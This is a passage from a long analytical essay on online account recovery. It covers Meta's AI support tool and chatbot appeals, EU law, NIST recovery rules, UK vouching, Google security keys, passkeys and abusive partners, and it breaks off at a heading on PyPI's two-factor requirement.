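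Turning off the tool took a recovery route away from people who really were locked out. Meta did not state in its letters how many of them were using it. The loss may have been modest, because Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other AI support running, according to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe.

The repair could exclude people for longer. Meta told Nebraska that, before relaunching the tool, it would make sure the system checked email addresses against existing account information. Suppose a woman opened her account with a work address and has since changed jobs. Like the hackers, she would ask for a reset link at a new address, and the repaired tool should refuse her. If she still had access to the old mailbox, she could probably use an ordinary reset link instead of the assistant. Without that access, she depends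 on another method, such as a selfie video, which cannot identify her unless Meta has a picture of her to compare it with.

Meta's use of AI in recovery may still have helped return more accounts than it let attackers take over. If the 30% improvement raised the success rate from 50% to 65%, it returned 15 extra accounts for every 100 hacked owners who tried. About 135,000 attempts would then offset the 20,225 takeovers. If the rate started at 10%, it would take about 674,000 attempts. Either number is believable, since Facebook and Instagram have billions of users. This comparison treats a returned account and a stolen one as equal, and it favors Meta by crediting AI with the whole improvement. It also does not excuse the bug, since a working email check would have prevented the takeovers with almost no harm to the people Meta had helped in 2025.

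### An appeal with no reachable person

In September 2026 Meta closed the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto. She told Karadeglija (2026), in *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human*, that she had lost 20 years of memories and could reach only AI chatbots. The SmarterArticles blog post *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays further details from CBC News. Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting the appeal, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. Meta said her account "doesn't follow our rules" but did not say which rule. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription she believed included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket.

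Meta banned Ault's account, so she had to show that she had not broken a rule. Someone who has lost a password only has to prove who she is, and that would not have settled Ault's case. The two problems can overlap when a hijacker's posts cause the ban. Ault suspects something similar because she found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the closure, but Meta has not said why it acted. Her case is therefore good evidence about appeals but weak evidence about account recovery. In both situations, though, the user needs someone at Meta who can consider unusual facts and has the authority to act on them.

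Many others report the same difficulty. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, received more than 750 public comments when it first considered a permanent account ban. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) says that many commenters could not appeal or never learned why they were banned, and that some had lost their accounts after strangers hijacked them. Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified and still got no meaningful help. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments don't show how often Meta bans accounts wrongly. The Board upheld the ban under review, which was for threats against a journalist. It also called for appeals in which users can explain themselves in writing and people review borderline cases, though it has no authority to hear such appeals itself.

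Meta had said in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. An appeal that fails within minutes does not appear to have had careful human review, though staff could have read it. Employees do step in when someone can reach them. The journalist in the Board's case got Meta to act because she knew employees there. CTV News describes two banned users who got their accounts back only after the BBC contacted Meta's press office. Staff still used discretion in these cases, but it benefits people who have a friend at the company or a reporter interested in their story. Lipsky's overloaded officials also had favourites, but applicants could stand in line to see them.

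### What EU law requires

Ault would have had stronger rights in the European Union. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, applies when a platform removes content, or suspends or closes an account, because the user posted something illegal or broke the platform's terms. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it solely by automated means. Article 17 also entitles the user to a statement of reasons. Under these rules, a platform would struggle to defend a one-line explanation and an appeal that a chatbot closed permanently. However, the rules do not entitle the user to speak to anyone, and the staff's review could be very brief.

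Article 20 does not help a person who has only lost a credential, such as her phone, because the platform has made no decision about anything she posted. If a hijacker gets her account banned, she can use Article 20 to challenge the ban, but she may still have to prove that she owns the account before anyone will consider her complaint.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions on any subject. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with that person or if the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A company may also make such decisions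 where a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards.

An automatic refusal to restore an account might count as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the user would also have to show that it affects her seriously enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, and found that human involvement in most of those decisions was little more than symbolic. A shopkeeper who takes all her orders through Instagram could make a similar case, but it would be harder for someone who wants her holiday photographs back. She could instead request a copy of her data under Article 15, though the company may first demand the proof of identity she is struggling to provide.

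Article 12 of the DSA is less well known than either, but it fits a lost login better. It requires online services to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, and it is not limited to disputes about content. A locked-out user in the EU should therefore be able to reach a person, but the article does not require that person to have the power to restore the user's access.

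## The US federal standard for account recovery

The US federal standard goes further than European law, which may let a locked-out Instagram user reach a person at Meta but does not set out how that person should decide whether the user owns the account. NIST published the current version of the standard in several volumes in July 2025. The volume on logging in, SP 800-63B-4, has four pages on account recovery, and the volume on identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4, has the rules on exceptions.

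Federal agencies must follow the standard, and companies may choose to. It uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. Most of its restrictions on recovery are requirements, while most of its provisions for helping people in unusual circumstances are only recommendations.

### The four methods

A provider, meaning whoever runs the login, has to support at least one of these methods:

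| Method | What the owner presents | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | A random code of at least 64 bits that she printed or wrote down in advance | No set limit, but only once |
| Issued recovery code | A random code of at least six digits that the provider sends to an address on her account | 10 minutes by text or voice call; 24 hours by email; 21 days by post in the 48 adjoining states, 30 days elsewhere |
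| Recovery contact | The same kind of code, which the provider sends to someone she named in advance | Up to 24 hours longer than an issued code |
| Repeated identity proofing | Documents and other evidence, as when she first registered | No code involved |

Saved codes are longer because they may have to stay secret for years. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values. A six-digit code has only a million, but it soon expires, and the provider must stop accepting guesses after at most 100 consecutive failures. That gives a guesser a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. NIST chose the limit of 100 to balance the risk of a lucky guess against the risk that owners would use up their attempts and need recovery.

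Providers must store saved codes in scrambled form, so support staff cannot read one out even to an honest caller. Providers must also let people register at least two addresses for issued codes, and must test each new address by sending a code to it. Recovery contacts help only people who have someone suitable to name. A provider can repeat identity proofing only if it has already established the owner's identity, which excludes pseudonymous accounts. If it kept a photograph of the owner or a good copy of her documents, it may simply check that the person recovering the account matches them.

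None of the four methods uses security questions, and Google's records support leaving them out. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, analysed millions of attempts to recover Google accounts and found that about 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not remember their answers. Codes sent by text message worked more than 80% of the time, and emailed codes nearly 75% (Google, 2015). Questions that were harder to guess were also harder to answer. While 76% of users could give their father's middle name, only 22% could give their library card number and 9% their frequent flyer number. Some people had made up answers so that they would be harder to guess, but they did so in predictable ways, which made the answers easier to guess.

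Users who had registered a phone may have differed from those who relied on questions, so the comparison is not controlled. The gap is still large enough to favour codes, although nearly a fifth of attempts by text message failed. Some companies have been slow to act on this evidence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft will not remove security questions from the password reset tool in its workplace login service until March 2027.

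### How much evidence each account needs

The evidence required depends on the strength of the account's login, which NIST grades by authentication assurance level (AAL).

- At AAL1, a password alone may be enough to log in, and any one code is enough to recover the account.
- At AAL2, login takes two factors. To recover the account, the owner can present two codes from different methods, or one code plus a factor she still has, such as her password. She can also repeat identity proofing, if the provider has checked her identity before.
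- At AAL3, login takes a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device. The AAL2 options usually apply here too. But if the owner originally proved her identity in person at the highest level, the provider must compare her face or another biometric with the one it collected then.

A text message and an email both count as issued codes, so those two together are not enough at AAL2.

The AAL3 rule falls short of Saxe's principle that recovery should be at least as secure as login. Many AAL3 accounts can be recovered with a password and an emailed code, which, unlike a security key, can be captured by a fake website. Amft and colleagues criticised commercial websites for much the same weakness, but in their backpack experiment they knew the passwords and controlled the mailbox, and the federal standard accepts that combination at AAL2. The standard is safer than the websites' practice only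 if the provider prevents the same mailbox from being used to reset the password.

NIST partly compensates by requiring the provider to notify the owner after every recovery, at all the email addresses and phone numbers she has registered for notices, and to explain how to object if she didn't make the request. The provider must also write to her by post if the account is at AAL3, if it has no other way to reach her, or if the only other address is the one that received the recovery code. But by the time she reads the notice, an impostor may already have access to the account. Three of the websites that Amft and colleagues tested waited between 3 and 14 days before removing the second factor, and sent several warnings during that time. The delay gives the owner time to stop an impostor, but it also makes a legitimate applicant wait up to two weeks.

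NIST restricts biometrics in general because they are not secret, strangers can often obtain them online, and the usual error rates do not account for deliberate impersonation. The standard's ban on voice biometrics fits this reasoning. The ban would have made no difference to the Clorox attack, because it does not stop a provider from reading out a code over the phone or an agent from believing a caller.

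### Where staff may use judgement

A provider may add its own recovery method, and NIST gives the example of contact with one of the provider's agents. The provider must base the method on a risk analysis and document it. This is the closest the recovery rules come to a clerk who hears someone's story, but they do not specify what the analysis must cover or what evidence the agent needs.

The standard also leaves unclear how the clause fits with the assurance levels. At AAL2 the provider "shall" require one of the listed combinations, and none of them includes an agent's decision. On a strict reading, an agent can guide someone through the listed options but cannot substitute their own judgment. On a looser reading, the documented risk analysis justifies departing from the list. An agency that fears an audit would probably choose the strict reading.

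The rules on trusted referees, the staff who can make exceptions in identity proofing, are much more detailed. Referees can help with recovery only when the provider repeats identity proofing. NIST says the people who may need a referee include homeless people, disabled people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by disasters. Referees learn to recognise forged documents and compare faces, and the provider must reassess those skills every year. Referees must record the evidence they saw and their decision, and give reasons if they refuse.

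Referees' training also covers signs that someone is manipulating the applicant, such as distress, confusion or coercion. A woman who has lost her phone and cannot reach her benefits may well be distressed and confused without anyone manipulating her, and a referee needs time to tell the difference.

Referees matter because NIST allows automated checks to reject some honest applicants. Software that scans identity documents may reject up to 10% of genuine ones, and software that compares faces may reject up to 1% of genuine matches. If a system only just met both limits, about 109 of every 1,000 honest applicants would fail at the first attempt. NIST also allows the document software to accept up to 10% of forgeries.

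This part of the standard describes attackers who use generative AI to forge faces and documents, then feed the forgeries directly into the checking software. Providers must look for fake cameras and signs of manipulation. On video calls, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of her face. NIST accepts that these measures will not stop every attack and that every form of remote identity proofing, including those with staff on the call, is vulnerable in some way. The four pages on account recovery do not mention AI.

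An applicant reference vouches for the applicant's identity, a detail such as an address, or a circumstance such as homelessness. The provider must first check the reference's own identity at least as thoroughly as the applicant's, and explain the legal risks of vouching. This protects against invented references, but it is a heavy burden for a neighbour who agrees to vouch.

Providers do not have to offer either form of help to adults. They must support references for children, document how they handle exceptions, and run a complaints process that people can easily find. Trusted referees were optional in the previous edition, according to NIST's *A.9 Use of Trusted Referees*. Identiverse's *Understanding NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* (2023), conference slides on the draft of the new edition, listed mandatory referees as a major change, but the final text only recommends them.

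In its comments on the draft, ID.me, which sells identity checks, argued that a strict selfie check would prevent so much fraud that the savings could fund better customer service for people who had trouble with it. That is a reasonable bargain if someone enforces it, but the rules on referees do not require anyone to spend the savings that way.

### Vouching in the UK

The British counterpart to the applicant reference is the vouch. Services that follow the government's *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (Good Practice Guide 45, or GPG 45) can count a vouch as evidence. The detailed rules are in *How to create a vouch as evidence of someone’s identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026), which takes effect with version 1.0 of the UK's framework for digital identity services.

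The person vouching must already know the applicant and hold, or have retired from, a listed position of authority. The list includes accountants, dentists, doctors, civil servants, airline pilots and permanent administrators at schools and GP surgeries. Relatives, partners and people who live at the same address may not vouch. No minimum length of acquaintance applies unless a service sets one. The service photographs the applicant during the process, and other services may rely on the resulting record for up to six months.

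A vouch has limited weight under GPG 45, which scores each piece of evidence. A vouch scores at most 2 for strength, and only 1 if the service checked the voucher's own identity to medium confidence or lower. It scores at most 1 as proof that the identity belongs to the applicant, and it cannot replace the separate fraud check.

The US rules contain no list of accepted professions and no ban on relatives, so each provider decides which relationships to accept. The British rules have both, which makes collusion harder because a professional who lies risks their career, and relatives, who may have a motive to lie, are excluded. But the British rules also exclude the people most likely to recognise the applicant and be available at short notice. Someone who has recently arrived in the country or has no regular doctor may not know anyone in a listed profession.

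The British rules on video calls warn about masks, make-up and prosthetics but do not mention synthetic video. A service can also collect a vouch by telephone, but it must assess whether that is secure enough and check the identity of the person vouching.

There seem to be no published figures on how often people in Britain use vouches, or how often services refuse them. Some checks do not accept them. For example, a vouch does not meet the rules for an official criminal-record check, according to Personnel Checks' *Vouching for DBS Checks*. NIST requires a record of every session with a trusted referee, but its rules on referees do not require providers to publish totals. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether these exceptions work in practice.

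### A lost phone and a new address

Suppose a woman has an AAL2 account with a federal agency, which checked her identity when she opened the account. She logs in with a password and an app on her only phone, which she has now lost. She never saved a recovery code, and she moved house last month.

Email is probably her easiest way back into the account. She borrows a laptop, opens her mailbox, and enters the emailed code and her password within 24 hours. But if her email provider also requires a code from the lost phone, she has to recover the mailbox first, and a commercial email company does not have to follow the federal standard.

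She cannot receive a text message until her phone company moves her number to a new phone. A code sent by letter would go to her old address, but it would be valid for 21 days, so redirected post might reach her in time. If the new tenant opened the letter, they could not use the code without her password.

If she has also forgotten the password, she needs two codes from different methods. Without a saved code, one of the two must come through a recovery contact, so no combination of codes will work if she never named one. If she named her sister, the sister would have up to 24 hours and 10 minutes to pass on a texted code.

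She could then repeat identity proofing, in person if she has no device with a camera. Her driving licence shows the old address, so an automatic comparison with current records may fail. Under NIST's rules, if a provider offers trusted referees for mismatched details, the referee must consider evidence of a recent move, such as a tenancy agreement. If the licence went missing with the phone, she may also need an applicant reference. This could be her sister under the American rules, if the provider accepts relatives, or her former doctor's receptionist under the British rules, if the receptionist is a permanent administrator there and knows her.

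A provider can comply with the standard without offering adults recovery contacts, referees or references. The standard recommends repeated identity proofing but does not require it. If the provider offers only codes, the account holder can file a complaint or hope that the provider has created a recovery method that uses an agent. The recovery rules set no deadline for the provider to complete the recovery, although the account holder must use a texted code within 10 minutes.

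### An approval request on an unusable iPad

Henry Dickson of Roswell, New Mexico, had been an Amazon customer for more than 20 years when an update disabled his iPad. Elliott (2026), a consumer advocate, describes his case in *Is there a way out of this Amazon account recovery black hole?* Dickson restored the iPad, reinstalled the Amazon app and tried to log in. Amazon asked him to approve a notification in the app on that same iPad, but he could not see the notification because he was not logged in.

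Amazon had a page where customers could upload a driving licence to prove their identity, but he had to log in to use it. He spoke to about a dozen representatives over several days. Most promised to escalate the case, and each escalation produced an email with a link to the same page. A specialist team had him email his identification, and a representative confirmed that it had arrived. He then received an automatic reply saying that the address did not accept email. Meanwhile, he had no access to his Kindle library or his Prime benefits.

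Elliott contacted Amazon, and Dickson emailed an executive around the same time. Amazon then said the account had been "compromised" and removed the old password and second factor. Dickson faced one more obstacle, a message that his phone number was already in use, before he regained control.

This is one customer's story, and columnists have reason to choose striking cases, so it shows how recovery can fail but not how often it does. There is no sign that AI impersonation was involved. Amazon had good reason to be careful if someone really had broken into the account, but that does not explain why only logged-in users could reach the document page. The federal rules would have allowed a much simpler solution at AAL2, where a password and a code sent to his phone or mailbox would have been enough.

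Amazon also paid for a dozen conversations that resolved nothing. Elliott notes that front-line agents rarely have the authority to bypass 2FA, and advises customers to write to executives instead. Amazon therefore still had a manual override, but customers had to know whom to ask for it.

### Recovery on live websites

Support staff are still a common last resort, at least in published recovery instructions. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered a second factor. The most common recovery method was contacting support, listed by 491 sites (38%), followed by backup codes, listed by 451 (35%). Another 321 (25%) published nothing about recovery. Only 30 mentioned photographs or official identity documents, and almost all of those were cryptocurrency services.

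The researchers opened accounts on 71 sites, and the recovery methods described in the help pages matched those offered on only 9. Of the 39 sites that gave them backup codes, only 6 tried to confirm that the researchers had saved them. The codes were less necessary than the instructions implied, since the researchers recovered their accounts without them on 22 of the 39 sites. An owner who had thrown the codes away therefore had a better than even chance of recovering the account, but a thief with the password and access to the mailbox might have had the same chance.

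Rao and Sonkeri (2025) studied recovery from the attacker's side in *Lost & Found*. They presented results for 22 popular websites at Black Hat, a security conference, and reported at least one security issue on every site. They excluded the 13 most popular sites, along with any that required a real identity or did not support a second factor. The issues they counted range from a missing activity log to flaws that let a stranger take over an account, so a site could be counted without having a serious flaw. They tested only automated recovery, so the results do not show whether staff would have done better.

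Some of the flaws would breach the federal standard. Some sites accepted unverified recovery addresses, so a typing error at registration could give a stranger control of an account. Rao and Sonkeri also give the example of a recovery link that stayed valid for a week, when the federal limit for email is 24 hours. On other sites, recovering an account didn't end existing sessions, so the owner might not notice that an intruder had recovered it. Rao and Sonkeri recommend requiring two factors for every recovery, which is close to the federal rule for AAL2.

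In one of their attacks, someone who knows only the owner's recovery address requests recovery repeatedly until the site blocks the account as suspicious. This locks the owner out, though the attacker never gains access. Stricter limits on recovery attempts make this attack easier.

Some services also demand more proof when a request looks more suspicious. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) examined this practice at Google and four other services, and found no sign of it at Dropbox or the games shop GOG. The practice can spare most owners extra work, but it could be hardest on someone using a borrowed laptop in a new home, because her request looks much like a thief's.

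At some services, even a sympathetic agent could not restore everything. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's own devices hold the keys to her data, so the provider cannot read it. Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed recovery at such services and found that most rely on the user to store a recovery key herself. If she loses both that key and her devices, staff cannot restore her photographs, even if they are certain who she is. Blessing and colleagues think this arrangement discourages people from turning on encrypted backups, and suggest that services reconsider trusted contacts as a recovery method.

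## Google's security keys and the users who fail login checks

Like end-to-end encryption, a security key relies on a secret that stays on the owner's device. The owner cannot read the secret, so no impostor can talk her into revealing it. Google began moving its employees from login codes to security keys around 2014 and later published figures on how often its ordinary users fail other login checks.

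### How a key signs a login

Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, who worked at Google, describe the design in *Security Keys* (2016). When the owner registers a key with a website, the key generates two linked numbers. It gives the public number to the website and keeps the private one secret. The key uses the private number to sign messages, and the website uses the public number to verify the signatures, but nobody can feasibly work out the private number from the public one. Each login then takes five steps:

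1. The website sends the browser a challenge, which is a random number for this login only.
2. The browser adds the name of the website it is actually connected to and passes both to the key.
3. The key checks that it created this pair of numbers for that website, and refuses the request if it did not.
4. The owner touches the key to show that somebody is present.
5. The key signs the message, and the website verifies the signature.

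The FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind the standard, paraphrases the signed message in its slides as a promise that a user is present, followed by the challenge number and the website's name.

Suppose a criminal copies a bank's login page and puts it at bamk.com. The customer may not notice the misspelling, but the browser passes the page's actual domain to her security key, which has no private number for it. A one-time code doesn't protect her in this way, because she can type it into the fake page or read it out to a caller, and the criminal can enter it at the real bank a few seconds later. With a security key, she has nothing to read out, so even a perfect copy of her bank manager's voice doesn't help the criminal. A captured signature can't be reused later either, because the next login has a different challenge.

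Touching the key does not show who is present, so a thief who steals it needs only the password to log in. Malicious software on the owner's computer can also misuse an account while she is logged in, and a caller may persuade her to do something harmful after a secure login. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes callers who posed as IT support and got employees to connect a malicious app to their company's Salesforce system, which holds customer records. In a similar attack in June 2025, intruders copied contact details of small and medium-sized businesses from one of Google's own Salesforce systems. The description of the campaign does not mention cloned voices.

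Security keys also don't protect account recovery, just as the second factor didn't at Clorox. A criminal can go to the real website, report the key lost and get in with an emailed code. When the real owner loses the key, staff cannot rebuild it, because in Google's reference design the website stores an encrypted copy of the private number that only the original key can decrypt. Staff have to decide on other evidence whether to accept a new key.

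### Results among Google's staff

Google had given security keys to more than 50,000 employees when Lang and colleagues reported on the change. Logins became markedly faster. Most employees received a tiny key that stayed in the computer's USB port, so they only had to touch it. Most had previously used a similar USB device that typed a code, but they had to find it, plug it in, click the right box and submit the form. In the period studied, 3% of logins with codes failed, and none failed with keys.

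Employees needed more help with codes than with keys throughout the changeover, although requests for help rose slightly while Google was distributing the keys. Google's support department estimated that the change saved thousands of hours a year. The company spent more on hardware because it provided one key per computer, about two per employee, but Lang and colleagues considered the extra cost worthwhile. This also gave many employees a spare key without their having to plan for a loss. The paper does not explain how Google checked the identity of employees who lost all their keys.

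The evidence on takeovers is less detailed. Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had found no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts since early 2017, when it made keys compulsory for its more than 85,000 employees. It did not say how many there had been before, so we don't know how much the keys helped. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that the security benefit is hard to measure because it consists of attacks that did not happen. Still, having no known takeovers in a workforce that size is impressive, particularly at a company that attracts capable attackers.

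Lang and colleagues list fake websites, reused passwords, interference with network traffic and malicious software as the threats that prompted this change. AI impersonation is not among them, but keys also protect against a caller who uses a cloned voice to try to get an employee's login. They don't stop the caller from persuading the help desk to make an exception.

### Checks that stop thieves and owners

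Most Google users have no security key, so the company relies on other checks when a login looks suspicious or someone asks to recover an account. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) tested these checks using 2017 and 2018 data on over 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million attempts made mostly by genuine users. In the table, phishing attempts come from criminals who stole passwords in bulk through fake pages, and targeted attempts come from attackers who singled out a particular person.

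| Check | Phishing attempts blocked | Targeted attempts blocked | Genuine users who passed during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a prompt on a registered phone | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% | 42% |
| Code to a backup email address | 92% | Too few cases | 22% |
| Security question | 93% | Too few cases | 22% |
| Date the account was opened | 91% | 100% | 13% |
| Stating the phone number on the account | 26% | 50% | 61% |
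| Printed backup code | Too few cases | Too few cases | 7% |

The last column counts people as failing if they gave up or chose another check. The percentages for targeted attacks are rough, with margins of error of 20 points or more for the phone number and the opening date. Automated bots were much easier to stop, and codes sent to a phone or backup mailbox blocked all of them. Bots could still give the owner's backup email address 27% of the time, probably from leaked data.

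Phone prompts did best overall. They protected better against attackers than text messages did, perhaps because a prompt shows the location and type of device used for the login, which may alert the owner to a stranger. Security questions did well against phishers because victims could not remember the answers and so could not give them away. Only 38% of genuine users who tried to answer their question during recovery got it right. The result for printed codes is also discouraging, given how often websites offer them as the main protection against a lost phone.

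Security keys blocked every attack, but the sample was small. The margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points, and only two targeted attacks involved a key. The way keys work is a stronger reason to trust them than these results.

Google chooses the strongest check that it thinks the owner can pass, and doesn't let someone who fails try a weaker class of check. This stops a thief from looking for an easier question. But an owner whose phone breaks can be locked out until she gets back to a device or network that Google recognises, even if she could answer every question Google might have asked.

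*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's announcement of the research, reports that 38% of users did not have access to their phone when challenged and another 34% could not recall their secondary email address. These figures may overstate both problems. According to the paper, 62% of people on an unfamiliar device passed the text-message check and 66% correctly named their secondary email address, so exactly 38% and 34% did not. If the announcement took its figures from there, they include people who gave up, tried another check or mistyped the code, and possibly some hijackers. The two percentages also come from separate checks, so they cannot be added to give 72% of users.

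Many people who fail at first get in later. About half of those recovering an account (49.7%) succeeded in a single session, and 93.8% had access within a week. Some of the remaining 6% may not have tried again. However, everyone in this group was using a device or network that Google already knew, so the woman with the stolen bag and the borrowed laptop would probably have done worse.

Google does not appear to have updated these measurements. The closest recent figures come from the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), which surveyed 11,000 adults and 1,400 workplace decision-makers in ten countries. Three-quarters of the adults had turned on a passkey for at least one account. In the past year, 33% had suffered a known account compromise or received notice of a breach. Of the organisations, 89% were confident they could restore an employee's access if a passkey was lost.

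The alliance exists to promote this technology, and its summary makes the results look better than they are. The summary lists "35% reductions in helpdesk costs", but in the detailed results, 35% of organisations introducing passkeys had seen fewer password reset requests, and the size of the reduction is not given. Confidence in recovery is also a weaker measure than Google's counts of people who got back in. The consumer survey was conducted online among adults who log in regularly, so it would have missed many of the people who have the most trouble logging in.

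### Recovery under Advanced Protection

The Advanced Protection Program has the strictest login rules Google offers to the public. Google recommends it to journalists, activists, political campaign staff and others at high risk of targeted attacks. Members need a security key or passkey to log in on a new device, and they go through extra checks if they have to recover the account.

Someone with ordinary two-step login who loses a security key can use a backup code, a computer she previously marked as trusted, or a prompt on her phone. Google's *Fix common issues with 2-Step Verification* says a member of Advanced Protection who has lost her key can use only a backup key. Without one, she has to go through account recovery.

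Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* tells a user who has lost her keys to submit a recovery request, wait "a few days" and order replacement keys in the meantime. Google emails her at her recovery address when she can log in, and she then has to turn Advanced Protection on again. Ordinary users with no second step left may wait three to five business days, so the strict programme is not obviously slower. Google does not publish how many of these requests succeed. She also needs access to her other mailbox to read the notice. Many people in the study by Doerfler and colleagues found that kind of access hard, though people who join this programme are probably better prepared.

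For a reporter with confidential sources, a few days without email may be better than a break-in. Spare keys reduce the risk of having to wait, but only if she can get to them. Google advises members to carry a key when they travel. If a thief steals a reporter's bag while she is abroad, she can't use the spare in her desk at home until she returns or someone sends it to her.

An employee who loses her security key has more help. Her employer replaces the key, and she may have a badge, a personnel record and a manager who knows her. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, organisations that were confident about recovery most often relied on an administrator (51%), while 40% used checks by a manager or colleague. These people can establish who she is without the missing key. Google's public help pages describe no equivalent to a manager, although Google has since let users name recovery contacts.

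The public also pays for its own keys. The basic model in KrebsOnSecurity's article cost $20 in 2018, and Lang and colleagues found some for $6. At $20 each, two keys for all 85,000 Google employees would have cost about $3.4 million, but Google also saved support time. A member of the public who spends $40 on two keys gets the security but none of the savings from fewer support calls. Some groups get free keys, such as political organisations through Google's partnership with Defending Digital Campaigns.

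### Passkeys that synchronise

People who already have a suitable phone or computer can use passkeys without buying anything extra. In *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, Mattukat and Lichter (2026) describe a passkey as a pair of keys on the user's own device, which signs a challenge much as a security key does. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.

If a passkey cannot be copied off a phone, an owner who loses the phone also loses the passkey. Most people use passkeys that sync through a password manager or an account with a company such as Apple, Google or Microsoft. When the owner logs in to that account on a new phone, her passkeys come back. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) concludes that syncing reduces the risk of losing access but does not remove it. The benefit depends on how many of her devices hold copies. Some password managers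 also encrypt everything with a master password, and if she forgets it, the company may be unable to recover her passkeys.

Synchronising therefore replaces many small risks with one large one. If she can recover her Apple account, she may get back into dozens of others, but if she can't, she may lose the passkeys for all of them. An impostor who recovers her Apple account may get into those other accounts too. Google warns members of Advanced Protection that an iPhone's iCloud backup includes passkeys and login data, so someone who breaks into their iCloud account may also be able to get into their Google account. It recommends adding security keys to iCloud too. Without them, the security of an account under Google's strictest protection might depend on how Apple handles a stranger who claims to have lost a phone.

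Many websites keep the old password as an alternative so that owners who lose their passkeys can still log in, but criminals can steal that password. *The State of Passkeys*, an academic study with nearly the same title as the FIDO Alliance's survey, tested 103 websites and found critical flaws in how 18 of them implemented passkeys. These flaws could let attackers take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock out the owners.

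Bhardwaj, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 victims for *Understanding How Users Prepare for and React to Smartphone Theft*. Many had prepared little beyond setting a screen lock. Victims lost photographs and access to services such as online banking. Codes sent by text message complicated their recovery because the messages went to the stolen phone's number. One victim, who had kept banking, a credit card and personal documents on the phone, described its loss as "a nightmare". Synchronised passkeys would help such a person only after she had regained the account that stores them.

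Passkeys could suit people who struggle with passwords, a problem captured in the title of a study of older Irish adults, *I'm 73, you can't expect me to have multiple passwords* (2025). But these people may also need help to set up a passkey, and the relative who helps may end up controlling the account. A low-income household that shares one phone has no second device to hold a copy of the passkey. If the phone breaks, the household may lose access to the passkey until it can afford a repair on payday.

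### When a partner registers a passkey

Designers of security keys and passkeys assume that the attacker is a remote stranger. An abusive partner may know the victim's PIN, handle her phone every day and have helped set it up. In *A Framework for Abusability Analysis* (2025), Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues examined how such a person could misuse passkeys at 19 online services. An abuser with brief access to the victim's phone or account can often add or copy a passkey, then keep getting into the account from another device.

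Changing the password may not end this access, though victims may reasonably expect it to. Among the services where the researchers could check, only eBay automatically cancelled passkeys when the password changed. At TikTok, and apparently at CVS and Porkbun, they found no way for a victim to cancel a copied passkey. Removing a passkey may also fail to log out an intruder. At Adobe, GitHub, LinkedIn and Samsung, an intruder who was already logged in still had access an hour later. An abuser can also delete the victim's own passkeys to lock her out, although in these tests she could get back in with her password if the abuser had not changed it.

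In a second study, *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (2026), Daffalla, Myers and colleagues tested whether people could repair the damage. They asked 31 people to investigate and secure test accounts at Google, PayPal and LinkedIn to which an intruder had added a passkey. Twenty needed help to identify the intruder's passkey, and nobody fully secured an account alone. All the participants had university degrees and most had some computer training, so the wider public would probably find the task at least as hard.

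The services' own tools caused some of the trouble. Google's Security Checkup, which guides users through securing an account, did not cover passkeys, so some participants finished it and wrongly believed they were done. Google also labelled the owner's and the intruder's passkeys almost identically. PayPal and LinkedIn told users to delete a removed passkey from the device that held it, which here was the intruder's phone. Many participants deleted every passkey, including the owner's, to be safe.

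Stricter recovery checks can make things worse for victims of domestic abuse. Google gives weight to familiar devices and networks, and an abuser who lives with the victim may have access to both. A victim who has fled with a new phone has neither, so she may look more like the thief. An abuser who can use the victim's real phone may not need to imitate her, with AI or otherwise.

Seven participants in the second study advised abuse victims at a specialist clinic. Several wanted to discuss the intruder's passkey with the client before removing it. Some victims are safer if they document the access and leave it in place for a while, because an abuser who suddenly loses access will know that the victim has found out.

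## The Python Package Index after compulsory two-factor authentication

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the public library of add-on software for the programming language Python. It opened in 2003, and the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs it with volunteers. By early 2026 it had over 700,000 projects and more than a million users. Google's employees had a support department when they switched to security keys, but the programmers who publish free software on PyPI had to adopt a second factor when almost nobody was available to help if they lost it.

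A project's maintainers can upload new versions of it. Anyone can download these without an account, and many people do so unknowingly, because projects often depend on other projects, which the installer also fetches. A thief who takes over a maintainer's account can publish malicious code under a trusted name, and it may run on the computers of people who have never heard of that maintainer. Some of those people maintain projects themselves, so the thief can use their accounts to spread the attack.

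### Why every maintainer needed a second factor

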